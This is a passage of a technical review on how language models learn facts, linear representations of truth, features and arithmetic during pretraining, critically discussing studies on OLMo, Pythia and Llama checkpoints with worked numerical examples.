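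The jumps in the 7-billion-parameter model were no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion. They did not grow even when the team trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate. The general machinery may have formed before the first checkpoint, which would explain this, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The 1-billion-parameter model was much less stable at its first checkpoint than later, so smaller models may need more training before they can store facts reliably.

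After the last exposure, the share of the gain that remained fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

share kept at step t₂ = share kept at step t₁ − a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its peak gain between 10 and 100 steps after the peak, and the same amount again between 100 and 1,000 steps. The table gives this loss for the 7-billion-parameter model on paraphrased test sentences.

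| Inserted text and sequences per batch | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, 2,048 | 24 points | 25 | 21 |
| Paraphrased, 2,048 | 20 | 23 | 21 |
| Identical, 128 | 24 | 29 | 29 |
| Paraphrased, 128 | 25 | 32 | 30 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing slows forgetting, and that this may explain why removing duplicates from training data helps models. Their evidence is weak. Paraphrasing made no difference on these sentences at the last checkpoint, and with the smaller batches the paraphrased facts faded slightly faster. The paraphrased and identical repetitions also used different facts. Identical repetition produced larger jumps, and at the normal batch size both conditions ended with similar gains.

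Larger batches seemed to slow forgetting. For identical text at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the fitted lines reach zero after about 95 billion tokens with the normal batch size and about 3 billion with the smaller one. Measured in steps, the difference is about twofold (23,000 versus 12,000). Tokens are the better measure here, because a fact's mentions are separated by an amount of text, whatever the batch size. But all these end points are extrapolations, since the team followed the facts for only about 1,500 steps after the exposures ended. The smaller batches also produced larger jumps, which would offset some of the faster forgetting.

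### How small jumps add up

Chang and colleagues propose that a model can never learn a fact if it forgets each exposure completely before the next. A simple example shows how the same jump can lead to gradual learning or to none. Suppose each exposure adds 0.6 to the log probability of the answer, which starts at −7 (a probability of 0.0009). A share of this gain remains after t steps:

share kept = 1 − 0.25 × log₁₀(t), until it reaches zero at 10,000 steps

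We also assume that the gains from different exposures add up and fade independently. After 100 steps, half of the first gain is left, so the log probability is −6.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0012. For each step, the table shows the probability just before any exposure due at that step.

| Exposure | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
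| Every 100 steps | 0.0012 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |
| Every 10,000 steps | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

The model gradually learns the first fact but never learns the second or third. Some of each gain on the second fact survives until the next exposure, but after 10,000 steps the model loses old gains as fast as it adds new ones, so the probability stops rising. Keeping part of each gain is therefore not enough to learn the fact in this example. Real facts may behave differently, because repeated exposure or related facts could slow the forgetting.

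If the first fact were scored by accuracy, it would seem to appear suddenly, once its probability passed that of the most probable wrong answer. Chang and colleagues measured only log probabilities, so they did not observe when OLMo would produce the invented facts.

### Whether later checkpoints learn less

Another group found that later checkpoints were worse at acquiring facts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, link this to how widely a model uses its feed-forward layers. Each of these layers adds up a set of stored vectors, giving each one a weight that depends on the input. The team averaged the size of each vector's weight over many tokens and converted the averages into shares p that sum to one. They then calculated the entropy of each layer:

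entropy = −Σ p × ln p

"Knowledge entropy" measures how evenly a model uses its vectors, not how many facts they contain. It is the sum of the entropies of all layers. If a layer has four vectors and uses them equally, its entropy is 1.39. If one vector has a share of 0.85 and the others have 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.59. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining in OLMo 1B and 7B.

The team then trained OLMo checkpoints further, mainly on biomedical abstracts, and inserted the invented passages from the earlier study. Later checkpoints learned less of the new material and lost more of their existing abilities. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on fewer vectors overwrites them more often. The final checkpoint learned more and forgot less when they made its inactive vectors more active, but it did not match an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy, so low entropy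 can explain only part of the decline.

These results need not conflict with the constant jumps that Chang and colleagues found. Chang and colleagues continued training on OLMo's own data and measured the jumps soon after each exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues switched to a new kind of text and tested the models at the end. Kim and colleagues' main setup also used a learning rate of 0.0004 for every checkpoint. The 1-billion model's original rate was close to that at 168 billion tokens but well below it at 1.5 trillion, so later checkpoints underwent a larger change in learning rate. The team tried other rates too, but giving all checkpoints the same rate does not remove this difference.

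### Facts that never appear

Models may never learn some facts, however long they train. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with the Pythia architecture on a mix of synthetic biographies and web text. When the biographies covered 320,000 people, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing if they made up 25% of the text or less, and improved steadily once they made up more than 30%. With biographies of 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of the text, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. The validation loss showed the same kind of threshold, so exact-match scoring did not create it.

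These thresholds are abrupt across separate runs with different data mixtures or model sizes, but this does not mean that recall appears suddenly within a run. Longer training did little to remove them. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. Above a 40% share, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the share. Below that, it grew much faster as the share fell, possibly faster than exponentially.

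Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Suppose a model could use a little more capacity to lower the loss by 5 units on web text or 3 on biographies. It does best to use all of it on web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful web patterns, so the same extra capacity might lower the web text loss by only 2 units, and biographies become the better choice. If the biographies are equally common, they all become worth learning at about the same point, which makes the threshold sharp.

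The theory predicts how often a fact must appear for a model with M parameters to learn it:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α, which is unrelated to the α for uneven sampling, measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The team estimated α at 0.283, which implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 19 times rarer, while the measured relationship implies about 14 times rarer. The theory describes fully trained models, so it predicts which facts a model will learn but not when it will learn them.

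Forgetting between exposures seems a less likely explanation for these failures. The 70-million-parameter model saw each person about once every 170 million tokens, while OLMo 7B accumulated gains from exposures about 420 million tokens apart. However, OLMo is 100 times larger, so the small model could still forget faster.

The capacity theory also suggests that a model could learn more from fewer facts. In one test with the 410-million-parameter model, recall was near zero with all 1.28 million people. It was 40% when the team kept a random 56% of them, which made each one more frequent, but still near zero when they kept 62.5%.

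Natural text mixes facts of very different frequencies, so many thresholds could add up to a gradual rise. Gu and colleagues looked for such thresholds in finished Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Within each family, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. This fits the theory, but page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in the training data, and testing finished models cannot establish when they learned each fact. For a different task, comparing entities, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that the data mixture determined which phases of learning appeared, and when.

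## Linear representations of facts, truth, space and time

To complete "The capital of France is", a language model passes its activations (the numbers in its internal state) for "France" through many layers. The layers can transform these numbers in complicated ways, but for some relations a single linear function gives nearly the same answer as all the layers together. Researchers say a model represents information linearly if a linear function can read it from the activations.

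Researchers can look for linear representations even in checkpoints that still answer questions badly, so these representations might be an early sign of a skill. But a representation can form before the skill, after it or without it, so researchers need to measure separately when each appears.

### One map for a whole relation

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied maps that take a subject such as France towards its answer. Let s be the activations for the subject in a middle layer, and o the final activations just before the answer. The aim is to find a matrix W and a vector b such that

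o ≈ Ws + b

for every country. If the map works, the model's output matrix turns Ws + b into "Paris" when s stands for France and into "Rome" when it stands for Italy.

The method estimates W and b from the model's computation on eight examples. For each example, it calculates the slope of o with respect to s, or how much o changes per small change in s. W is the average slope, and b is the average of o minus slope times s. Suppose s and o were single numbers, with s = 1, o = 4 and a slope of 3 for France. France alone would then give W = 3 and b = 4 − 3 × 1 = 1. If s is 2 for Italy, the map predicts 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, which is a good approximation if the model's layers also give about 7. In practice the slopes come out too small, so the team multiplied each relation's W by a constant.

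Two scores measure the quality of a map. Faithfulness is how often the map and the full model predict the same token. An early checkpoint can score well on faithfulness by predicting the same common token for every input, so Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality, the share of edits to the activations that change the model's prediction as intended. For example, they used W in reverse to calculate how to change the activations for "Miles Davis" so that the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet", then made the change and ran the remaining layers. A high causality score is evidence that the model uses the information that the map extracts.

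Maps fitted to examples that the model got wrong worked about as well as maps fitted to correct ones, so a good map can be fitted to facts that the model doesn't produce correctly. The team could therefore use the same eight examples at every checkpoint.

### Counting names up to each checkpoint

Merullo and colleagues suspected that a map forms once a model has been trained on enough text in which subjects appear with their answers. They tested 24 factual relations, such as a country's largest city and a person's mother. They excluded a landmark's continent because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

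Because Ai2 publishes the order of OLMo's training data, the researchers could search the training batches, about 2 trillion tokens, for some 10,000 names. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. A sequence with both "France" and "Paris" may not mention capitals at all, so the count only approximates how often the fact is mentioned. They repeated the count for eight checkpoints of OLMo 7B and 1B, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, they used the finished model and counts from the whole dataset.

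Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with how often the subjects (0.66) or answers (0.59) appeared. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. A good map is very likely above these levels, but some rarer relations also had one.

Relations reach a fixed count at different times because some come up far more often than others. The table shows when three relations would reach the OLMo thresholds. The first two are invented, and the third uses the real figure for stars and their constellations, which co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole dataset.

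| Relation | Average co-occurrences per 100 billion tokens | Reaches 1,000 (OLMo 7B) | Reaches 4,000 (OLMo 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2,000 | 50 billion tokens | 200 billion |
| Less common | 100 | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Star and constellation | about 1 | about 95 trillion | about 380 trillion |

The gaps between checkpoints make the timing somewhat uncertain. The common relation would cross the threshold for the 7B model between the checkpoints at 41 and 104 billion tokens, and a study would date the relation's linear map to the later checkpoint.

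### Whether frequency is the cause

Within one relation, the count and the amount of training rise together, so either could explain why a map improves over time. Comparing relations at the same checkpoint is more informative, because the total amount of training is the same for all of them. At 41 billion tokens, relations with high enough counts already tended to have good maps, while rarer ones did not.

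Common relations differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Among the five that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the best maps were for countries' currencies and largest cities, and the worst were for company bosses and constellations. Countries are a small, well-defined group, which might make a single map easier to fit regardless of how often the relation appears. A causal test would train two models on text that differs only in how often one relation appears, and check whether the map for that relation forms at a different time. Merullo and colleagues did not run this test because of the cost, and they make no causal claim. Gu and colleagues varied the share of biographies in the training text, and recall changed sharply, which makes an effect on maps plausible.

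The thresholds for different model sizes are also uncertain. They come from three models, and GPT-J differs from the OLMo models in its data and in how the team counted co-occurrences.

The team also trained a regression on the map scores and the probabilities of correct answers in OLMo 7B to predict how often answers appeared in the training data. For relations the regression had not been fitted on, about 70% of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. When a regression trained on OLMo was applied to GPT-J, 65% of predictions were that close, compared with 42% when it used only answer probabilities and accuracy. The method did little better than guessing the average when predicting how often a subject and answer appeared together, which is the quantity the thresholds describe. Individual predictions could also be erratic. The estimate for "Princess Diana" was 5,826 when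 the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

A good linear map and good recall usually occur together, but either can come first. At one point in OLMo 7B's training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65% and an accuracy of 42%. For constellations, accuracy reached 84% with a causality of 44%, so the model could recall facts that no single linear map captured. Using the map to date when the model learned to recall those facts would give a date that is too late, or no date.

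### What a probe finds and what the model uses

A map approximates the model's own computation. Researchers train a probe on labelled activations to find the direction that best predicts the label, but the model may not use that direction.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, (1, 0) after a plural subject and (−1, 0) after a singular one. The model's preference for "are" over "is" is the dot product of these activations with the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. If that difference is (0, 1), the preference is always zero and the model does no better than chance, but a probe that reads the first number is always right. If training changes the difference to (0.5, 1), the preference becomes 0.5 for plurals and −0.5 for singulars, so the model answers correctly even though its activations have not changed.

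He and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Pythia 6.9B. By step 512, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens or on random numbers stayed near chance, so the result did not come from the wording or the classifier alone. None of the output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints produced the right verbs from the step-512 activations, so in this case the activations also had to change.

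For next-word prediction in general, the output matrix does lag behind the activations. When He and colleagues combined Pythia 1B's activations from step 256 with its output matrix from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.50. At step 512, the same swap lowered the loss by only 0.15.

They then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. The task was to predict how common the next token would be. With the slowest rate, the gap between probe and model closed by step 2,048, compared with step 1,024 in the others. After 10 billion tokens, all the runs had losses within 0.06 of one another. A setting that hardly affects the final loss can therefore change when an early skill appears in the model's answers. Each setting had only one run. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the output matrix holds about 42% of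 the parameters in these models, compared with 10% in Pythia 1B.

### How a direction for truth can form

In fully trained models, one direction in the activations can separate true statements from false ones across subjects such as arithmetic and geography. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training to predict text could produce such a direction because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A model that recognizes one falsehood can then better predict the next claim.

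Their evidence from real text is weak because it shows that denials cluster in the same articles, but not that errors do. In a collection of labelled news articles, 2.1% of events were labelled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. The label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, and "The talks did not take place" is a true sentence about such an event.

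To study the idea in isolation, the team trained small transformers on sequences of two subjects and two attributes, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. A model that can tell which kind of sequence it is reading saves this much loss on the second attribute, if there are many possible attributes:

saving = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

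Tracking truth reduces the loss by 0.69 when half the sequences are true, but by only 0.056 when 99% are, which is the share the team mostly used. With a higher share of true sequences, the truth direction formed later, and with no false sequences it never formed.

The main model had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward layers. It memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches and gave them almost all the probability even after a false statement. A probe could not separate true statements from false ones until about batch 7,500, when its score rose abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized answer after a false statement, so it had begun to use information about whether the statement was true.

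The separation depends on normalization, a step that rescales the activations to a fixed length. When the attribute matches the subject, the model's prediction and the word in the input largely cancel out. When they do not match, both remain and the activations are longer. In a simplified version of the model, with the relevant weights set to 1, the length is √2 after a true statement and √6 after a false one. The activations also include a fixed component of size 1 that marks the position in the sequence. Normalization divides this component by the length, which gives 0.71 for true statements and 0.41 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate the two using that component alone.

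Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with short English sentences and more standard transformers, training on one relation at a time. The models again memorized first and developed the truth direction later. They still had far less to learn than a real language model, and the researchers had built the clustering of falsehoods into the training text.

### Truth in Pythia's checkpoints

The team also tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B. Each prompt contained several factual statements, and those before the last were either all true or all false. The table shows some of the results. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how much more spread out the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones.

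| Step | Facts recalled | Truth probe | Extra spread after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 130,000 | 86% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases in the small models, but note that the second phase is more gradual and starts before memorization has finished. The probe results barely show two phases, because recall and the probe's score rose almost together. By step 20,000, recall had reached 75% of its final level, and the probe's score had risen 77% of the way from chance to its final value. This may be because a model cannot identify a statement as false if it has not learned the relevant fact, and Pythia keeps learning new facts throughout training.

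Small differences in the probe's score between checkpoints mean little, since the score was 0.38 at step 0, well below chance, and fell by 0.05 late in training before recovering. The mechanism seems to differ from that of the small models. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and the team found no sign that normalization creates it.

The best evidence that a model uses a truth direction comes from the finished Llama 3 8B. The correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after two true ones. Researchers then added three times the average difference between activations for true and false statements to the activations at one layer. This generally made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. Finding out when the direction began to affect answers would require the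 same intervention at earlier checkpoints.

### Places and dates

Linear probes can also recover quantities. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on activations for names, and the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They used fully trained models, including Llama 2, so their results do not show when these representations form during pretraining.

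To find when these representations form during pretraining, researchers would have to test a probe on countries left out of its training, or check whether it puts cities in the right order within a country. Otherwise, a probe that detects only a city's country can place every French city in the middle of France and still score well on a world map. The frequency thresholds for factual relations also do not show when these representations form, because linking France to Paris requires no information about where either is.

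### Following features through pretraining

Probes and maps find only what researchers look for. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which finds its own set of features and follows each one across checkpoints. It approximates the activations for each token as a sum:

activations at checkpoint t ≈ Σ (strength of feature i on this token) × (direction of feature i at checkpoint t) + constant

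Each feature has the same strength at every checkpoint, but its direction and length can change. A length near zero means the feature is absent from that checkpoint. As a check, the team trained ordinary probes to detect the features, and the probes made fewer errors where the crosscoder gave a greater length.

One study used 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 6.9B, focusing mainly on one middle layer in each model. Some features were present in the random initial weights and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after the stage in which predictions mostly follow the frequencies of words and word pairs. Feature directions also turned by almost 90 degrees at about that time.

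Some features then formed abruptly and others gradually. More complex features tended to peak later, but complexity accounted for only about 10% of the variation (a correlation of 0.31 across 100 features, which the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated for complexity on a five-point scale). In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Pythia 1B already has an induction head by step 1,000, so the first copying head and the features linked to copying can appear at very different points in training.

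To connect features with a skill, Ge and colleagues tested sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". At each checkpoint, removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's ability to choose the right verb, and keeping only a few dozen restored most of that ability. These tests are much better evidence that the model uses the features than the time at which they form, though they cover only a few simple tasks.

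The features that a crosscoder finds depend partly on the choice of checkpoints. He and colleagues used a similar method on the output matrix of Pythia 1B, and 24% of the features peaked early and faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also followed features through training and report clear thresholds in training time and model size, but these don't establish thresholds for skills. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, the shift towards broader grammatical features continued after accuracy levelled off.

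### A collapse in the first thousand steps

Another way to study activations is to measure how many directions they use, without asking what any direction represents. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, used a measure called RankMe:

RankMe = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each singular value's share of their sum. A singular value measures how far the activations spread along one of a set of independent directions. If the activations spread equally along four directions, RankMe is 4, and it falls towards 1 as the spread concentrates in a single direction.

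Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. RankMe dropped sharply on every task in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. The drop was largest in the layers nearest the output. Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters showed the same drop and recovery.

Billa argues that the collapse is an early sign of a skill, because on hard tasks it always came before the model reached 50% accuracy. But this order was almost guaranteed, since the collapse happened in the first 1,000 steps and no model learned addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication at the middle level of difficulty before step 2,600. Models often learned copying and other easy tasks during the collapse, and in those cases it was not an early sign. The smallest model's activations for multiplication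 also collapsed, but it never reached 50% accuracy on multiplying two-digit numbers.

Pythia 2.8B shows the same difficulty. On a test of logical deduction, RankMe changed about 49,000 steps before the skill appeared, while easier tests showed no gap. The deduction test has only 26 questions, and the model got about half of them right at the end of training. With so few questions, the skill's appearance can't be dated precisely, and a warning 49,000 steps ahead spans a third of the run.

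## Arithmetic and numerical comparison

A language model that completes "226 − 68 =" with "158" may have carried out a general procedure for subtraction, recalled the answer from its training text, or combined several rough rules that together leave only one likely number. All three get the same score on a test. If a model depends on rough rules, its arithmetic score can rise for most of training because it keeps adding rules, and it may never learn a procedure that works for every number.

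### How rough rules produce one answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched Llama 3 8B and 70B, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B for the parts that produce answers to short arithmetic problems. Each prompt had two numbers, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign. Every number was small enough to be a single token, so the models gave the whole answer in one prediction.

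To find the parts that mattered, the team ran a model on one prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced the output of one component with its output for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They scored the effect on both answers:

effect = ½ × [(rise in p(38) / old p(38)) + (fall in p(158) / new p(158))]

Suppose the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are 2 and 1, so the effect is 1.5.

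In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then build up the answer there, and a linear probe could read it accurately only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. A neuron in these layers is the weight given to one of the layer's stored vectors, which can raise the scores of particular tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's preference for the correct answer.

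Many of these neurons follow a simple pattern, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a pattern in one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the scores of answers.

The table shows how such neurons could pick out 158. The first neuron is the one just described, and the other two are invented. Each of the three adds one point to every number that fits its pattern.

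| Neuron active for "226 − 68 =" | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result from 140 to 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

None of the three neurons identifies 158 alone, and they can act in any order. The example also shows why accuracy might rise unevenly as a model acquires them. With only the first neuron, 31 numbers tie for the top score, and a random choice among them is right 3% of the time. Adding the neuron for a final 8 leaves three candidates and raises the chance to 33%. Adding the third neuron leaves only 158 and raises it to 100%. The three neurons are equally strong, but most of the gain in accuracy comes when the last one is added.

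Nikankin and colleagues were able to classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by type of heuristic. They then removed the neurons for one heuristic at a time and compared the effect on 100 prompts that fitted its pattern with the effect on 100 that did not. For example, removing the neuron for a final 8 would make errors more likely on 226 − 68 but not on 226 − 69. The team concluded that these heuristics together account for most of the models' correct answers.

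The 91% figure is somewhat generous, because a neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts expected for a heuristic, and the team had drawn up the list of heuristics by looking at the neurons' patterns. They also used only prompts that the models answered correctly, which keeps noise out of the analysis but reveals less about why the models get other sums wrong. Every answer was a single token, so the results may not extend to longer numbers, which a model has to write as several tokens.

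### Heuristics across Pythia's checkpoints

Nikankin and colleagues used the checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B to find out whether the heuristics were the first method or replaced an earlier one, which the finished models alone can't show. A model might, for instance, memorize common sums first and form more general neurons later.

The heuristics appeared throughout training, and the set gradually came to resemble the one at the final checkpoint. This suggests that the model accumulated them over time, but neurons can form before a model depends on them, so the team also needed to know how much of the model's accuracy the heuristics explained at each stage.

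Removing the heuristic neurons from an early checkpoint can test whether the model first relied on another method that the heuristics later displaced. Suppose the checkpoint gets 20 sums out of 100 right. If it still gets 18 right without those neurons, it must have another way of finding most of the correct answers. If it gets only 2 right, the heuristics, or something that shares their neurons, produced the other 18. Nikankin and colleagues report that the heuristics explained most of the model's behaviour even early in training, so they found no sign of an earlier main method.

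The test requires the model to get some sums right, so it cannot show what method the model used before then, even a useless one such as answering every sum with a common number like 10. The result does count against the idea that Pythia first memorized its correct answers and then switched to rules.

### Frequent numbers and rare ones

A general procedure for multiplication would work about as well for rare numbers as for frequent ones. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test how much accuracy in arithmetic and question answering depends on frequency in the training data. In multiplication, the gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers grew during training and was larger in larger models.

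*Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling* reports a marked change across its tasks after step 65,000, or 45% of training. From then on, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on items whose terms were common in the training text. This correlation was absent from earlier checkpoints of the same models and largely absent from smaller models throughout training.

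A model that gets almost everything wrong cannot have a large accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers, so a small gap early in training does not show that models start out general and become dependent on frequency later. The invented figures below show what happens if a model learns the same skill for frequent numbers first and for rare numbers later.

| Accuracy | Step 20,000 | Step 60,000 | Step 100,000 | Step 140,000 |
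|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent numbers | 2% | 30% | 85% | 95% |
| Rare numbers | 1% | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| Gap | 1 point | 25 points | 60 points | 20 points |

The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers grows for most of the run, but the model improves on both and can handle most of the rare ones by the end. If training had stopped at step 100,000, the model would have seemed to have learned little beyond the common numbers. A growing gap therefore shows that the gains so far went mainly to common numbers, but it doesn't show whether longer training would close the gap. Similarly, small models may have shown no correlation because they were too inaccurate for one to appear.

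Frequency may also not be the only cause. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 37, regardless of how often each number appears. To separate the effects of frequency from those of difficulty, researchers could change how often selected numbers appear in the training text, much as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns.

The frequency gap is compatible with the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues found, though it limits how general those heuristics can be. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 should help with rare numbers as well as common ones. But if training mostly strengthened neurons on sums with common numbers, a rare number might activate too few of them to single out one answer. Neither study tested this explanation. Both imply that an average arithmetic score is weak evidence of how well a model handles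 numbers that were rare in the training text or missing from the test.

### Digits and school grades

Arithmetic on longer numbers has parts that a model could learn separately. People usually add from right to left, because each column may pass a carry to the next. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) split tasks like this into subskills, such as predicting each digit and handling the carry, and tracked each one during transformer training. The models often learned higher-place digits before lower-place ones, or learned several subskills at the same time.

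Models may learn the higher digits first because they can do fairly well on them without the lower ones. Two random last digits produce a carry 45% of the time, so a model that adds the tens and ignores the carry still gets the tens digit right 55% of the time. A rough sense of the answer's size would also help with the first digit but not the last. The order therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models used a left-to-right procedure.

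Subskills learned in parallel could also interfere with one another. *Shattered Compositionality* reports that models then made "mixing errors", inconsistently combining parts of different learned behaviours, especially on inputs unlike their training data. A rising score on familiar sums could hide such errors.

Tests based on school mathematics show the order in which models learn a broader range of skills. Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman built MathCAMPS, a set of synthetic problems covering 44 skills in the US Common Core standards from kindergarten to eighth grade, and used it to test checkpoints of several open models. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes the part of their work that used OLMo. At each checkpoint, the model received two worked examples before the problem to show it how to format the answer.

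The order in which the models learned skills correlated with the school curriculum. For example, they tended to learn simple arithmetic before algebra. Their training text was not arranged by grade, so the curriculum did not set this order directly. Because this is only a correlation, individual skills could still appear well before or after their school grade. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, models also learned multistep arithmetic after copying, string operations and simple facts.

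Part of the match may come from the tests, because schools teach easier material first and problems for later grades often need more steps. As with exact-match scoring of long answers, one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves only 24% of four-step problems, so it could seem to lack a skill that it shows on one-step problems. Easier operations are probably also more common in the training text, so models would tend to learn them first.

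According to Ai2, even strong models sometimes failed follow-up questions that changed one number in a problem and asked for a new answer. These failures may mean that the models had learned methods tied to particular numbers rather than a general method. They could also come from the longer prompt, since the model has to keep the original problem and the change apart. Gains on word-problem benchmarks such as GSM8K late in training need to be analyzed separately, because developers often add mathematics text at that stage.

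### Three ways to choose the larger country

The question "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" has only two possible answers, which makes it easier to work out why a model chose one. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers three methods a model could use. The model could name the country that appeared more often in its training text, name whichever country came first (or last) in the question, or compare the true areas. For this question, the frequency method gives the wrong answer, France, which appears about 211 million times in the OLMo 2 training text, against 67 million for Brazil.

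At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues recorded which of the two countries the model considered more probable and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. For a question that names A before B, it has the form:

p(model chooses A) = σ(b + w₁ × ln(count of A / count of B) + w₂ × ln(value of A / value of B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The counts stop at the checkpoint being tested, and the value is the country's true area. With France as A and Brazil as B, the frequency term is ln(211.5 / 67.3), or 1.15, and the value term is ln(0.552 / 8.51), or −2.74, before the team put both on a common scale. The regression predicts France if w₁ is large and Brazil if w₂ is large.

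The constant b measures the effect of the order in which the countries appear. Chan and colleagues asked every question in both orders. Swapping the countries reverses the sign of the other two terms but leaves b unchanged, so a positive b means the model tends to choose whichever country comes first.

A method's importance is how many fewer of the model's choices the regression reproduces without it. If the full regression reproduces 90% of the choices, but only 72% without the true values, the importance of value is 18 percentage points. A method "dominates" a checkpoint if it has the highest importance there.

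This measure describes the model's choices, not how it makes them. It can also understate the role of a method that overlaps with another. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62), so when one of these terms is left out, the other can account for part of its effect.

### What happens when the training text changes

Chan and colleagues first trained transformers with 163 million parameters, which are small enough to train many times. These models did not learn the comparison from natural text alone, so the team mixed in sentences with a fixed wording that named two countries and then the one with the larger area. They trained on 1.1 billion tokens for two passes, with three seeds, and varied the share of these sentences.

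| Share of comparison sentences | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Choice by true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | continues to the end | never develops |
| 0.01% | the same | continues to the end | never develops |
| 0.1% | the same | short phase | from about step 2,500 |
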